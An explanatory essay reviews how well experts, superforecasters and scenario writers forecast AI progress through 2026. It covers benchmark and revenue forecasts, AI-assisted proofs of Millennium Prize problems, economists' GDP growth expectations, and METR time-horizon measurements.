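AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. A 50% forecast would have scored better, at 0.25. The logarithmic score separates the groups more clearly, at 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, because the experts thought the result almost four times as likely.

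The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A ratio of about 3 is a fairer summary of the four results than the product of their ratios, because they mostly reflect one surprise, the speed at which language models improved. The product is about 65, which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts tended to expect faster progress in their own subject, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median expert expected that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to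 be much cheaper than it was.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

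Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with their views on long-run risk. The next large group of questions will settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts by people who expected fast progress

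At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most of the 421 participants worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
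| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
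| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, except for a large miss on Cybench. The first column makes them look more impressive than they were, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey. That model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so some forecasters had a much higher starting point.

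The forecast for annualised revenue, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a year, was about half the true figure. The organisers' starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were already at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

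People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected them later, so a year's test scores gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, the same year. The scenario includes dated figures that can be checked against events. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted speed during 2025.

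The 65% is an average across categories, which they used because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was also behind their forecast, but mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

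If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both windows depend on the scenario's account of what happens once AI can do the research, which the 2025 figures don't test.

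The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among ten of its own predictions from 2025. This record is hard to interpret because the forecasters graded themselves, and it can look good or bad depending on how the partial hits are counted.

### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of 339 AI experts from universities, companies and policy organisations how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. The median answers were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A separate group of superforecasters gave almost the same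 probability for 2030.

AI reached that point within about a year. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November. Specialists were astonished too. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times, had never expected to see even a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

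The panel's 20% forecast, however, is for a question that settles as "yes" only under certain conditions. The Clay Institute must report a solution, and most of five specialists must agree that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains the Clay Institute's own rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Applying these rules, Mayland put the chance of a "yes" by 2027 at 2%.

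For the 2027 question to resolve as "yes", a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, so it will almost certainly resolve as "no". An expert who gave it 10% will then have a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent, even if that expert thought AI was decades away from such work. The 2030 question is still open. A solution would have to appear in a qualifying publication by the end of 2028, and Alpöge released computer code instead of a conventional paper. International Business Times reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize, and quotes its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

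The 2040 forecast is better evidence of what the experts thought AI could do, because a two-year delay matters little over 15 years. A quarter of them put the probability at about 30% or less. One mathematician on the panel wrote that the current generation of AI seemed unable to do such creative work "at all", and several others thought it would take a new kind of AI. These judgements about ability turned out to be wrong within about a year.

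Many of the experts who gave high probabilities cited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within about 18 months, or by about July 2026. OpenAI, not DeepMind, published the Navier–Stokes solution two months after that. Mayland gave Hassabis's remark more weight than anything else when he chose 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Others dismissed it as company talk.

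Other forecasts were no better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 for an AI to solve one of the problems independently and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered, and the question is stricter than the panel's because it requires the AI to work independently, whereas Alpöge steered the work on his proof.

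### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

Forecasters may tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate its effect on the economy. The tournament and the Millennium Prize question support the first claim. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists supports the second, as does METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down although experts had expected it to save them a lot of time.

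But there are exceptions on both sides. Simon was far too optimistic about ability, and so was the AI Futures Project about SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters in the 2025 survey badly underestimated revenue, an economic measure, even though most of them expected AI to change the world.

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, so it can exceed forecasts even if productivity grows slowly. In recent years, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI test scores and sales, while at least two prominent forecasts of AI's effects on work have been too high. Very few forecasts of GDP or total employment that take AI into account have reached their target dates, so nobody knows whether they are also too high.

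Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 10% chance of passing some threshold by 2030 and that economic growth would certainly double if it did, so she forecasts ordinary growth of 2%. If AI passes the threshold and growth stays at 2%, her growth forecast will be accurate even though she was wrong about both AI and its effects. Accurate growth forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI, unless she also gave forecasts for AI itself.

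### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for their study of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The researchers paid participants, who took about eight hours on average.

In the slow scenario for 2030, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

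The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth from 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the range that the typical member thought 80% likely to contain the true figure if AI progress is rapid.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth overall | Growth if progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
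| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

For 2025 to 2029, the economists also expected 2.5% overall, a little above the roughly 2% in most official and private forecasts, and 3.3% if progress is rapid.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be about $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the rapid path, with growth of 3.5%, compared with $43.7 trillion on the path economists expect, with growth of 2.5%. The economists think the rapid path would reduce the share of adults who work or look for work from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and that roughly 10 million of the lost jobs would be due to AI.

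Even so, these forecasts are far below the claims of explosive growth. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' ranges for the rapid path, they found only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s, and a smaller chance of 10% or more. The economists also gave the rapid path only a 14% chance of happening. The AI experts thought very high growth was more likely, and their combined forecast gave at least about a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more if progress is rapid.

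### How much of the disagreement is about AI itself?

Economists and AI experts give nearly the same chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, at 61% and 62% respectively. But if progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.5% and the AI experts expect 5.3%.

In a rough calculation, the economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress changes the growth forecast less than their disagreement with AI experts about its effect. The middle half of the economists put the chance between 7% and 20%. If growth is 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.34% otherwise, a 14% chance gives the overall forecast of 2.5%. A 7% chance gives 2.42% and a 20% chance gives 2.57%, a difference of 0.15 percentage points. Keeping the chance at 14% but replacing the economists' 3.5% with the AI experts' 5.3% raises the forecast by 0.25 points.

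This probably understates the importance of disagreement about effects, because Karger and colleagues found that people differed more within each group than between groups. They attribute most of the disagreement about long-run growth to different views of AI's effects, not its progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether very capable AI is coming.

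If economists knew that AI progress would be rapid, the typical economist's growth forecast would rise by only one percentage point and would still have a range six points wide. In their written reasons, the economists most often mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. Those with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

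The study is an imperfect guide to what economists think, because most of the thousands of experts invited did not take part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, although adjusting for this made little difference. They also answered before the mathematical results of 2026, which should raise the probability of rapid progress. It is unclear by how much, because the rapid state also requires robots that can work in any home.

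### The expert panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered some of its questions again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about AI's impact by 2040, rated on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity a level 8 and farming a level 9. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who answered both times raised their average forecast from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed. Superforecasters' predictions in the 2022 tournament had been the furthest below the actual results, so it makes sense that they moved most.

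The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057.

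In its first report, the panel estimated that 23% of its own members would choose the rapid description of AI progress in 2030. That figure is not a probability, so it isn't comparable to the 14% chance economists gave rapid progress. The report had seemed to present the 23% as a probability, and the institute changed the wording after a critic pointed out the difference in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

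AI nearly reached one of the spring survey's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

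The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated progress. On the path that matches its *AI 2027* scenario, the 80% time horizon would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. That would have required it to double about every six weeks from 3.1 hours in May. In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate after May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year, four times the panel's forecast and about a ninth of the scenario's.
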